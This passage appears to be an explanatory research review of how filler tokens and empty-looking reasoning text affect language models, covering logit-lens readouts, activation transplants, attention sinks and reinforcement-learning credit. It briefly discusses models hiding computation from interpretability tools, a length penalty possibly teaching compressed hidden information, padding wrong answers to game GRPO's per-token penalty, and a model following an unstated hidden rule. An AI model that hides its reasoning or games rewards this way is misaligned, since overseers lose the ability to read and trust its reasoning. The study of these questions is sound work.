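The same method works for values that the model calculates rather than recalls. For the systems of equations, the researchers paired questions that had the same arithmetic but a different value for the variable in the middle of the chain. They also tested whether the positions where the lens shows a fact are the ones that matter. In a two-fact sum, the target question might add tungsten and carbon and the donor question iridium and carbon, so only the first fact differs. With 50 dots there were 53 filler positions,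 and at 12 of them the first fact was the lens's top number in more than 15% of questions.

| Task | Positions transplanted | Donor answer's rank before | Places gained | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | All filler | 96 | 85 | 13% |
| System of equations | All filler | 236 | 221 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, first one differs | All 53 | 88 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Two facts, first one differs | The 12 that show it | 88 | 65 | 4.4% |
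| Two facts, first one differs | The other 41 | 88 | 12 | 0% |
| Two facts, second one differs | All 53 | 90 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Two facts, second one differs | The 16 that show it | 90 | 49 | 1.1% |
| Two facts, second one differs | The other 37 | 90 | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 positions with readable numbers accounted for 93% of the effect of the whole row, which is the best evidence that the lens finds something the model uses. If the numbers were a by-product, there would be no reason for those positions to matter so much more than the other 41.

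Even so, the model usually didn't give the donor's answer. On the systems of equations, the transplant changed about 35% of the answers, mostly to ones that were wrong for both questions. The answer position can still read the target's question directly, and DeepSeek V3 solves more than half of the one-fact sums without any filler, so the model may be combining its own result with the donor's. The "Answer:" tokens come after the dots and may also retain information from the original dots. The experiments don't separate these possibilities. One way to do so would be to repeat the transplant while blocking the answer position's direct access to the question.

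The transplants show that the contents of the dots influence the answer, but they also leave open how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the stored values. Part of the gain could have another cause.

### One forward pass, spread out

The dots might act as a hidden derivation, since a written derivation also puts intermediate values between the question and the answer. To compare the two, Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to DeepSeek V3 as it solved 500 systems of equations without filler, with 25 dots, and with written reasoning. In the example from their prompt, the chain of values is 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129.

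Without filler, the whole chain of values appears at the answer position, with the first values in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order across layers but are spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

This fits the limit on depth. Writing "79" would feed that result back into the first layer, but a dot does not, so the model has to compute 158 in a higher layer than 79. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) also classifies filler as wider parallel computation without added sequential steps.

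Even if the model goes through the same steps with and without dots, the extra positions could explain why its accuracy almost doubles with dots on this task. They may split the search for the relevant variables, or several of them may calculate the same value, so that a mistake at one does less harm. The comparison can't show which explanation is right. It is visual and covers a single task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that the model runs two different algorithms.

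### Reading the values without an answer key

To draw their maps, the researchers had to know which numbers to look for. They also built a procedure that starts without this knowledge and needs no training. It has four stages:

1. Record the residual stream at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the vectors from the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average over all questions at the same layer and position, which removes words that score highly whatever the question. Keep the 30 highest tokens at each point.
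3. Add up each token's scores over all layers and positions, and keep the top 50.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what numbers or concepts the first model was working on. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

One such list begins with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". A little further down are "5", "Np" and "uranium". Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93, so the question was evidently about those two elements. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 often represent a concept by its Chinese name even when the prompt is in English.

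The table shows how often the procedure found the hidden value in questions that the model answered correctly. To count as found, the value had to be among the top two numbers or words on the list in the column without a judge, or among the judge's first two guesses when there was one. For two-fact sums, both facts had to be there.

| Task | Model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
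|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Recovery ranges from 82 to 94% with the better judge, compared with 35 to 85% without one. When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%, so it is not simply guessing from the type of task.

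Sonnet relies heavily on context, though. On two-fact sums, removing everything except the numbers from the list lowered its accuracy on DeepSeek V3 from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as with no judge. Restoring the words and replacing only the two correct numbers with random ones gave an accuracy of 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2.

Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge picks numbers from the list and does not generate its own. This is true in most cases but can't be in all, because the judge still named both facts for 39% of the DeepSeek lists after the researchers had removed those facts from them. It presumably inferred the 5 from "boron" using its own knowledge of chemistry. The element's name is also a real trace of what the model was doing, but a judge that has to fill in the number would do worse on subjects where its knowledge is weaker.

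The systems of equations avoid this problem because their variables have nonsense names and nothing in the list gives a hint. The judge adds almost nothing there, and the 82% comes from the readout alone. When the middle value was not the top number, the top number was usually the next step in the chain (67% of these misses) or the final answer (14%). Only 5% of the misses were unrelated to the problem.

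Subtracting the average can also reduce accuracy when the filler consists of numbers. It made Haiku less accurate when the filler was a count to ten, apparently because it suppressed digits that were also part of the calculation. When the filler was dots, subtraction raised Sonnet's accuracy on two-fact sums from 73.8% to 82.4%.

### Animal names and Fibonacci numbers

Baherwani and colleagues asked why some fillers help a model more than others. They tested Qwen3-235B on counting the variables in a short piece of code. A 100-token list of animal names helped a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little.

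The order mattered in filler that mixed the two. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit of animals alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

They then used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers as filler, replaced the residual stream at all the filler positions with that from a run with animals, and let the model continue from there. The model has 94 layers. The table shows how much of the gap between the two fillers this closed, by layer.

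| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, but they add that early states may only steer later computation without containing any results. This caveat matters because replacing the states at the very first layer is almost the same as replacing the words, so it is unsurprising that the model then performs as if it had been given animal names as filler.

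The decline is more informative because it implies that most of the useful reading happens between layers 30 and 70, in the middle of the network. A patch at layer 30 changes only what later positions can read from the filler above that layer, yet it still closes the whole gap, while a patch at layer 70 closes none of it. The small negative values at the end may be noise, although Baherwani and colleagues interpret them as a sign that late animal states do harm in a Fibonacci context.

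Their third experiment used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the model's internal states. They averaged the residual stream over the whole filler and trained one probe for each of several layers. At layer 0 the probes were at chance (20%), which confirms that the early patches carried over something other than work on the question. By layer 75, a probe could predict the answer in 70.0% of cases when the filler was animal names, compared with 54.7% for Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler.

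All the probe results are multiples of 1/150, so the test set probably had about 150 questions, and each figure could be several points off. But the advantage of animals is consistent from layer 15 upwards. Like the logit lens, a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

Neither patching nor probing a single position revealed anything, so the information seems to be spread across the whole filler. In DeepSeek V3, by contrast, 12 positions carried nearly all the information about one fact, but the methods and tasks also differed. Qwen3-235B may also benefit from filler in more than one way, since some of its gain on multiplication remained when the filler positions could not attend to the question.

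### Attention sinks and punctuation

A row of dots could also attract 18% of the attention simply because the dots are attention sinks, tokens that receive a great deal of attention while carrying little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such tokens. In Llama and similar models, the first token gets the most attention of any token in 98% of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

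The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it goes to a sink. This is harmless if the sink's value vector, the content that attention passes on, is very small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sink tokens have the smallest value vectors in the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks also keep information from different tokens from mixing too quickly, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

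In the transplant experiments, swapping the dots' contents between two questions favoured the donor's answer, which should not happen if the dots were only sinks for spare attention. Individual positions are harder to classify. In the two-fact experiment, at least 25 of the 53 filler positions showed neither fact often enough to count, and some of these may be sinks. Sinks are not necessarily empty either, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis which found that they encode general information that affects the output.

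Ordinary punctuation may help explain why a model can use filler dots without being trained to. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that articles, commas and other minor tokens hold a surprising amount of information about the surrounding text, and that removing them lowers scores on standard tests. A model that has learned to store the gist of a sentence at its full stop might use a row of full stops as extra storage, but nobody has shown this for filler.

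Models also vary in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) gave three small models short logic problems and set the states at some tokens to zero. In GPT-2, the states at full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of twelve layers. This was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of no layers in Google's Gemma.

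Meaningless tokens can have an effect even when they come before the question, where they can't attend to it. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put long rows of slashes in front of maths problems, and all six models they tested improved, mostly by a few points or less. Each slash received almost no attention, but together the slashes slightly reduced the attention on every other token and added the same small vector everywhere. As a result, fewer of the values inside the first layer were close to zero. Changing those values directly, without any slashes, gave similar gains.

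This mechanism involves no work on the question. It probably doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, because Brauer and colleagues saw no improvement when they put their filler before the question.

### What the readouts miss

The logit lens can find only what resembles a token. A city, an element or a number up to a few hundred has a token or an obvious fragment of one, which is why Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with such values. A plan, a set of probabilities or an intention to deceive has no single word. Brauer and colleagues think a good judge might still infer such things from related words on the lens's list of tokens, but they have not tested this. The lens also misses calculations in the attention pattern itself, and anything a vector stores in directions that don't affect token scores.

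These experiments put no pressure on the model to hide its computation. A model under such pressure might learn to store its results in a form that no lens can decode.

Researchers have examined few models this way. Brauer and colleagues studied two in depth and checked a third, the reasoning-trained Kimi K2.5, on two-fact sums. When they suppressed its written reasoning, the two facts were the top two numbers in 80.6% of correct answers, and they again had separate places in the filler. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gain from filler on a wider range of problems, but their weights are not public, so outside researchers can't check whether they use it the same way.

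## Extra computation or only a cue: fillers compared with rituals

Outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of Claude Opus 4.5, so they cannot rule out that its higher score after a count to 300 comes from a cue rather than extra computation. If so, the count would help in the way Brooks and colleagues thought their ritual of salting a drawing did, through what the act meant to the person performing it.

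The idea predates the results on Opus 4.5. In 2023, after GPT-4 had done better on school maths problems with filler, a commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* argued that a fixed string cannot carry information about any particular question, so it should leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. The commenter supposed that GPT-4 contained several specialised networks and that its last stage of training had left it bad at routing hard questions to the strongest one. Filler might make the input unusual enough that the model processed it more carefully. The commenter overlooked that a string without information still adds positions at which a transformer can compute, but researchers have since been able to test predictions that follow from the routing explanation.

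### Changing the label

In the comments on *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a reader asked whether Opus 4.5 was responding to the description of the filler. Greenblatt's prompt had described the filler as extra space to process the problem, and the reader suggested calling it "distractor tokens" that gave the model extra space to forget the problem. Greenblatt tried several wordings on the competition problems.

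| What the prompt said about filler | Count to 300 present? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 45.2% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | No | 45.8% |
| Nothing | Yes | 50.4% |
| "Distractor tokens" will follow | Yes | 51.1% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | Yes | 51.1% |

Promising the model extra space without including any filler raised the score by 0.6 points, or about five of the 907 problems. Including the count without the promise raised it by 5.2 points, or about 47 problems. Calling the numbers distractors made no difference, but Greenblatt left out the part about forgetting, which made the test milder than the one the reader had proposed.

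Another reader objected to promising the model filler that never came, and suggested telling it truthfully that filler would follow with a certain probability. This would also make the experiment cleaner, because the model would read the same description whether or not the filler appeared.

Baherwani and colleagues found the same with other problems. They repeated the word "pause" after the question, then removed the hint about filler from the instructions. On multiplication, Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% with the hint, 80.8% without it and 71.8% with no filler. On nested arithmetic, it scored 52.5% with the hint, 51.7% without it and 45.8% with no filler. Brauer and colleagues mentioned "filler tokens" in their prompts to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 but never described them as room to think, and both models still improved.

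So the improvement does not come from the description. The filler itself could still be a cue, because the solved examples at the top of a prompt also contain it. Ten problems, each followed by a count and a correct answer, show what the count is for, so the model hardly needs a description as well.

### Changing the tokens

In the models that Brauer and colleagues tested, filler gave no gain when it came before the question. Opus 4.5 also lost most or all of its gain when the filler came first. On sums with one fact, accuracy with scrambled numbers and letters levelled off about ten points below accuracy with ordered ones. DeepSeek V3 reached roughly 62% with scrambled filler, compared with 72% with ordered filler and 54% with none. If strange text helped by making a model attend more closely to the question, filler should also have worked before the question, and scrambled filler should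 have worked better than ordered filler.

The position test is good evidence for computation, because it keeps the same tokens in the prompt but puts them where they can't attend to the question. It isn't conclusive, since a cue right before the answer could influence the model more than the same cue a few lines earlier.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the scrambling result. A scrambled count has as many positions as an ordered one, so the two should work equally well if only the number of positions mattered. Brauer and colleagues conclude that a sequence works only if it isn't disruptive. One possible reason is that unordered numbers next to a sum look like part of the problem, while a model can easily recognise "1 2 3 4 5" as irrelevant.

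The effect of filler length doesn't show whether filler provides extra computation or only a cue either. Extra computation should make performance rise steadily with length, but a longer cue may do the same because it is harder to overlook.

The best evidence that fillers act as cues comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. When the 17 fillers were ranked by Qwen3-235B's score on multiplication, the order roughly reversed once the prompt included solved examples. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered the score without examples but raised it with ten. The fillers that had been best became the worst.

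The examples don't change how many positions follow the question, so extra capacity cannot explain the reversal. They show the model what to do with the string. Without them, a row of digits after "What is 4,312 times 7,058?" could look like part of the problem. The examples also made the choice of filler matter much less. With 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of the change in accuracy across the 17 kinds of filler was 5.2 points without examples and 1.2 points with ten. Some of the order in the second ranking may therefore be due to chance, but the harm some fillers did without examples is too large to dismiss as chance.

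Qwen3.5-397B's scores changed far more. Its multiplication score fell to zero with each of three fillers: animal names, fruits and code words from the NATO alphabet. Repeating the word "pause" lowered the score by 79 points, while Fibonacci numbers, dots and digits of pi each raised it by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

The lists of words had disrupted the format of the model's answers. When Baherwani and colleagues mixed animal names into Fibonacci numbers, a mix with one-quarter animal names was enough to produce outputs so long that the server timed out. Accuracy also depended on how the model was served. Without filler, it solved 90.6% of the problems on the researchers' own machines and 99.3% through a commercial service.

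A format change could also create a false gain, but this is unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's results, because the researchers had already written "Answer:" for the model.

### Stopping the filler from reading the question

When a model's weights are public, researchers can block individual attention connections without changing the text. Baherwani and colleagues did this with Qwen3-235B on multiplication. In one test, they gave no solved examples, put a count after the question, and blocked the count from attending to anything before it. The stored keys and values at the count were then practically the same for every question, so they could not contain a partial product or any other result specific to the problem. The answer position could still attend to both the question and the count.

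| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Count after the question | 60.9% |
| Count after the question, unable to read it | 60.7% |

Almost all of the gain remained. The log-probability of the correct answer also rose by about the same amount with the block (0.641) as without it (0.630). If these are natural logarithms, the probability of the correct answer almost doubled in both cases.

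A further set of runs gave similar results. Accuracy without filler was only about 42%, which the paper doesn't explain. Accuracy with an unrestricted count varied between 47.2% and 50.8%, so differences of one or two points mean little. Most or all of the gain remained whether the researchers blocked only the question or everything before the filler. This was also true when they used random numbers as filler and gave ten solved examples.

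On this task, then, the gain did not come from the model working on the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may redistribute attention or change the positions of later tokens. Such effects are mechanical results of a longer prompt and need not involve "reading the situation".

### A shift in activations

Shi and colleagues put one such side effect into a formula for their rows of slashes. The output of attention at each later token becomes

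new output = λ × old output + b,

where λ is slightly below one, because the slashes take a little attention away from the other tokens, and b is a nearly constant vector contributed by the slashes. The researchers suspect that the resulting shift of first-layer activations (the values inside the layer's small network) away from zero helps because digits, operators and conjunctions, which matter most in a maths problem, have an unusually large share of activations near zero.

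They tested the explanation by removing the slashes and directly moving near-zero activations away from zero. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 72.4% to 73.4% with the direct change and to 75.0% with slashes. A small Llama model's score rose from 43.0% to 45.8% with the direct change and to 44.9% with slashes. Gains of this kind therefore don't require extra positions.

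The gains are small and depend on details. An improvement of 2.6 points on MATH-500 means 13 more problems solved. When comparing kinds of token, the researchers tried several lengths and reported the one that worked best, which favours the slashes. Replacing the slashes with question marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 69.6%. Putting slashes at the very beginning of the prompt also hurt performance, while repeating "he" 55 times before the question helped.

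These experiments also differ from the filler experiments in that the slashes stood between the instructions and the question, and the models could write out their solutions. When the slashes were at the end of the prompt, where filler usually goes, accuracy fell to zero because the model repeated them. Tokens that come before the question can change how the model processes every word of it. Later tokens never affect the computation at earlier positions, so filler after the question could produce a similar shift only at the positions that follow it, including the one where the model chooses its answer. Such a shift might explain the gain that Qwen3-235B kept when the counting tokens could not attend to the question, but nobody has tested this.

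### Where the comparison with rituals holds

No experiment has compared filler with rituals, so the comparison is an inference from separate research on each. The most obvious similarity is in method. To find out whether a ritual works through its meaning, researchers have to keep the act the same and change its label. Brooks and colleagues did this by calling the same counting and salting either a ritual or random behaviours. Greenblatt used prompts to do the same for filler.

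In the ritual experiments, the effect seemed to come from the label, whereas for Opus 4.5 nearly the whole gain came from the tokens and almost none from the label. But the ritual results were statistically weak and come from a retracted paper, so they cannot establish that people and models differ in this respect. The experiment is also easier to run on a model, because Greenblatt could tell the model to expect filler and then leave it out, while a researcher can't convince people that they have just counted to ten when they haven't.

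The two differ more clearly in timing. People perform a ritual before the task, when there is nothing yet to calculate. The participants who salted a drawing had not yet seen the arithmetic problems, so any benefit had to come from a change in their state that lasted into the task. The equivalent for a language model is filler before the question, which did little or nothing for Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. The slashes that Shi and colleagues used are closer to a ritual, because they come first and change how the model processes what follows.

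Filler after the question looks more like a pause for thought, but this comparison also fails. A longer pause gives a person more depth (steps that build on earlier results), while prefilled dots give a transformer only width (more computation in parallel). A person who hears 17 × 24 and pauses for a few seconds can work out 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408. With a few more seconds, they could divide the result by six.

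Rituals, as far as they work, seem to act mainly on arousal and attention. Reciting a prayer slows the breath, and pointing at a switch forces a worker to look at it. No experiment has shown that filler has a similar calming effect on a model, with dots reducing a state that resembles anxiety.

The second effect is easy to misread because a transformer's "attention" has little in common with a train driver's alertness. If pointing and calling has a counterpart among the extra tokens, it is the repeated question. Both work by presenting the relevant material again, which a row of dots does not do, and neither requires belief in the procedure.

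### Which gains need extra computation

The transplants between questions rule out a cue as the whole explanation for DeepSeek V3's gains on sums with recalled facts and on systems of equations, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the contents of the dots. The evidence for Kimi K2 is weaker because the researchers read the expected numbers at its filler positions but ran no transplants.

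The small model that Pfau and colleagues trained on 3SUM probably needs the extra computation as well. Its training data contained only these puzzles, so it is hard to see how a row of dots could have served as a cue. Its accuracy also rose with the number of dots it could use.

Opus 4.5 falls between these cases and the Qwen results. Rewording the prompt barely changed its gain from filler, but moving the filler before the question removed most of that gain. Extra computation is the more likely explanation, but ruling out a cue that depends on tokens directly before the answer would require access to the weights. The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro and most other closed models is even weaker because it consists almost entirely of scores.

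Several effects can be explained without extra computation on the question. They include Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication when the count had no access to the problem, Qwen3.5-397B's collapse with lists of words, and the improvements Shi and colleagues obtained with slashes.

Qwen3-235B did better at counting variables in code with animal names as filler. It may still have used the filler to work on the question, as the probe results suggest. Blocking attention from the filler to the code would test this directly, but Baherwani and colleagues report such blocks only for multiplication.

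## Empty-looking steps in written reasoning

A model's own reasoning can look as empty as a row of dots. Without being asked, the model may write "wait" and "hmm", restate the question several times, check a sum that was already right, or drift into words that make no sense. Training rewarded answers that came with this text, so the text may be common because it helps, or only because it was there when the model succeeded. Psychologists have long studied the second possibility in animals.

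### Accidental rewards

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described feeding hungry pigeons at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what they were doing. Each time, a food hopper swung into reach for five seconds. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept pushing its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum.

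Skinner thought that a bird did something more often if it happened to be doing it when food arrived. The bird was then more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrived, which Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe as a positive feedback loop. The habits could also continue after the food stopped. One bird that had learned to hop from side to side made more than 10,000 further hops after Skinner switched off the clock.

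Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with closer observation, and an observer recorded what four pigeons did in each second between feedings over dozens of daily sessions. In the first few sessions, three of the four mostly held their heads in the food opening, the act that most often coincided with food. This behavior then disappeared abruptly, although by Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, and the birds began to peck at the wall around the opening. One bird, which had not pecked before, made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions.

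Other acts, such as turning in circles and flapping, came mainly just after a feeding, when no food was due. Food rarely followed them directly, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for them too. Pigeons naturally peck at food, and Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the birds came to peck in anticipation of it, though they accepted that this did not explain every case. Skinner stood by his result. In a passage reproduced on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* pages, he treats accidental reward as some of the best evidence for the power of conditioning. He also wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times, but this only confirms that the birds form habits, which nobody disputed.

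An animal may do something that looks useless because it was accidentally rewarded for it or was already inclined to do it. Language models are also inclined to write "wait" and "hmm", because the human text they learn from is full of these words.

### Equal credit for every token

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models mostly rewards only the solution and ignores what the intermediate tokens say, as *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) notes. In the basic method, called policy gradient, each attempt changes the model's weights in proportion to

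(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(token *t* | everything before it).

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the average reward over all attempts. Each term in the sum is the direction to move the weights to make one token more likely. Every term is multiplied by the same R − b, so a decisive multiplication and a stray "hmm" get equal credit.

This looks like a recipe for superstition, but the errors cancel on average. Take a point in the reasoning where the model writes "wait" with probability *p*, and suppose that a single adjustable number controls this choice. An attempt with "wait" contributes (R − b)(1 − *p*) to that number, and an attempt without it contributes −(R − b)*p*. Over many attempts, the average push is

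*p*(1 − *p*) × (success rate with "wait" − success rate without it).

If the word makes no difference to success, the push is zero.

In a small batch, luck can still change how likely the model is to write a useless word. Suppose the model makes four attempts, gets two right, and writes "wait" with probability 0.5 in each, regardless of whether the attempt succeeds. Each attempt then pushes the number up or down by 0.25 with equal probability, and the four pushes cancel in only 6 of 16 cases. In the other 10, "wait" becomes more or less likely. With 16 attempts, the random part of the average push is typically about 0.06, while a word that raised success from 50% to 60% would get a push of only 0.025, so it takes many batches for the useful word to stand out. The pushes also shrink as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so a useless word that has become almost certain by luck may stay that way for a long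 time.

In the same formula, R − b was always zero for the pigeons, because they were fed every time and their average reward was 1. A learner that subtracted its average reward would have learned nothing from the free food, so Skinner's explanation requires a learner that doesn't subtract it.

Training consistently reinforces a word only if attempts that contain it succeed more often than those that don't. The word itself need not contribute anything, as long as the model tends to follow it with something useful. Suppose the model makes a real check 60% of the time after writing "wait" and never checks otherwise, and a check raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. Attempts with "wait" then succeed 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those without it, so training reinforces the word even though the check would have worked just as well without it.

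A real model also shares its weights across words and positions, so an update that makes checking more likely may make the phrases that usually come with checks more likely even where no check follows.

Training that applies a small penalty for every token steadily discourages useless words. Other methods accidentally favour length. The original version of GRPO, a widely used form of policy gradient, divides each attempt's update by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by padding its wrong answers.

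### Reasoning that outlives its use

The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that training can leave behind steps that were once useful, as evolution leaves vestigial organs. Early in training, a written step becomes common because it raises the success rate. Later, the model may learn to get the same result in a single forward pass. The step then no longer affects success, so training neither reinforces nor removes it.

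The post's main evidence comes from the model in *Do models say what they learn?*, a chat model with seven billion parameters trained to follow a hidden rule on loan applications, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned the rule but rarely mentioned nationality in its reasoning. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned before deciding. When it had to decide at once, it did so 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that no longer asked for an analysis.

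The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes what it calls a small reduction to the unfamiliar format. But a fall of 18 to 26 points is not small. If guessing would score about 50%, the model kept only half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The reasoning, or the extra positions it provided, may still have helped the model answer correctly.

Another result from the loan experiment is better evidence that training strengthens whatever correlates with reward. Some of the hidden rules depended on the applicant's income. An untrained model that mentions a high income usually approves the loan. When that was the right decision, training tended to make such mentions more common. When the rule was reversed, they usually led to the wrong decision, and training tended to suppress them.

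A commenter on the post doubted that useless text would survive training with a length penalty, and pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 had no such penalty. The post's author agreed that a penalty would probably remove the text, but warned that the penalty might also teach the model to hide information in fewer words.

### What can be cut

Researchers can also test directly whether a model needs such words. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as ordinary words such as "but", "check" and "now". Their method, NoWait, gives these words such low scores that the model almost never writes them. The table shows some of the results. AIME is an American mathematics competition,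 and the last three tests involve images.

| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | Words banned | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |
| QvQ-72B | MathVista | 73.5% | 70.9% | −30% |
| Kimi-VL | MMMU | 57.0% | 55.2% | −40% |
| Kimi-VL | EMMA-mini | 34.8% | 27.5% | −60% |

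The abstract's claim that NoWait shortens reasoning by up to 27 to 51% without making the models less useful is too strong. In the written maths tests, reasoning became 13 to 31% shorter and accuracy changed slightly in both directions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so over five runs a two-point change is three answers out of 150. The largest cuts came from the image tests, where accuracy fell in all eight comparisons. On EMMA-mini, Kimi-VL lost a fifth of its correct answers.

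The models also kept checking their work when the words were banned. In one example, Qwen3-32B still detected a false solution and discarded it without saying so. In mathematics, the models can therefore do without "wait", but they still need most of the text around it. When a prompt tried to suppress the whole reasoning process, QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2025 fell to 40.0%.

How much of that text they need depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on questions with four possible answers. They stopped each reasoning trace at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They trained a probe to read the answer from the model's internal states, forced the model to answer immediately, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had reached an answer.

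On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, long before Gemini could tell the answer from the text. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in between "performative". On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For R1, the rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose during the reasoning differed by 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one. The contrast between the tests was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

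According to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the paper by Goodfire, where most of the authors work, stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. The small loss on MMLU-Redux, the easier benchmark, could mean that the later text sometimes corrected a mistake, or that the probe misidentified the model's answer, since the probe's prediction replaced the model's own.

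These results also suggest that "wait" is a symptom of uncertainty. Answers for which the probe had high confidence contained half as many moments of hesitation or sudden insight as the others, although a single "wait" did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. A reader can learn something about the model from the word even if, as NoWait suggests, removing it doesn't change the answer.

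Restatements look even less useful. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) asked whether a model does better when it takes more words to carry out the same plan. Models write more on hard problems and also fail more often on them, so simply comparing long and short reasoning is misleading. Wang and Reid therefore sampled many attempts at each question from 25 models and paired attempts that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

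On MATH-500's 500 problems, the longer version made almost no difference to 13 reasoning models (−0.5 percentage points). Five models trained on R1's outputs gained 1.9 points. A separate model then labelled the extra text without being told which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer attempt won than when it lost, but checking was more common in some models. This correlation doesn't show that checking helped, because a check is also more likely to go smoothly when the answer was already right. Restatements are still the best candidates for superstitious tokens in this evidence, at least once a model has written enough to carry out its plan.

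### Extra room and related facts

Evidence that empty-looking text can help comes from questions that need no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for single facts, such as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. In its reasoning, it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run.

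They then replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set, EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from being in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy peaked at about 2,000 tokens and was lower with longer text.

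In a later part of the study, the model averaged 27.9% on the first set and 56.9% on the second when it used its own reasoning. If those figures cover the same questions, the repeated sentence produced about three-quarters of the gain on the first set and more than four-fifths on the second. Gekhman and colleagues still attribute most of the benefit to the content of the reasoning. They mainly measure whether any of up to 100 attempts is right, which gives more weight to answers the model rarely finds.

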